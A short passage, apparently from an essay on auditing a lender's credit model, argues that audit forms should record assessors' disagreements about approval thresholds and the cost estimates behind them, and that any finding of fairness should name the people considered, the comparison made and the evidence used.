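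The form should also record disagreement. If three assessors would keep the current threshold and two would lower it, the lender should print both views with the cost estimates behind them. Perhaps the three put the cost of a default at $2,000 and the two put it at $500. The lender could then interview people who have defaulted to find out which figure is closer. If all five accept the same costs and still disagree, more interviews won't help, and whoever makes the final decision should sign the form and say which rule they used.

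A finding that the model is fair needs the same four entries. "Fair to everyone" is a much broader claim than most audits can support. An assessor who has to name the people she considered, the alternative she compared the model with and the evidence she used will usually make a narrower claim.
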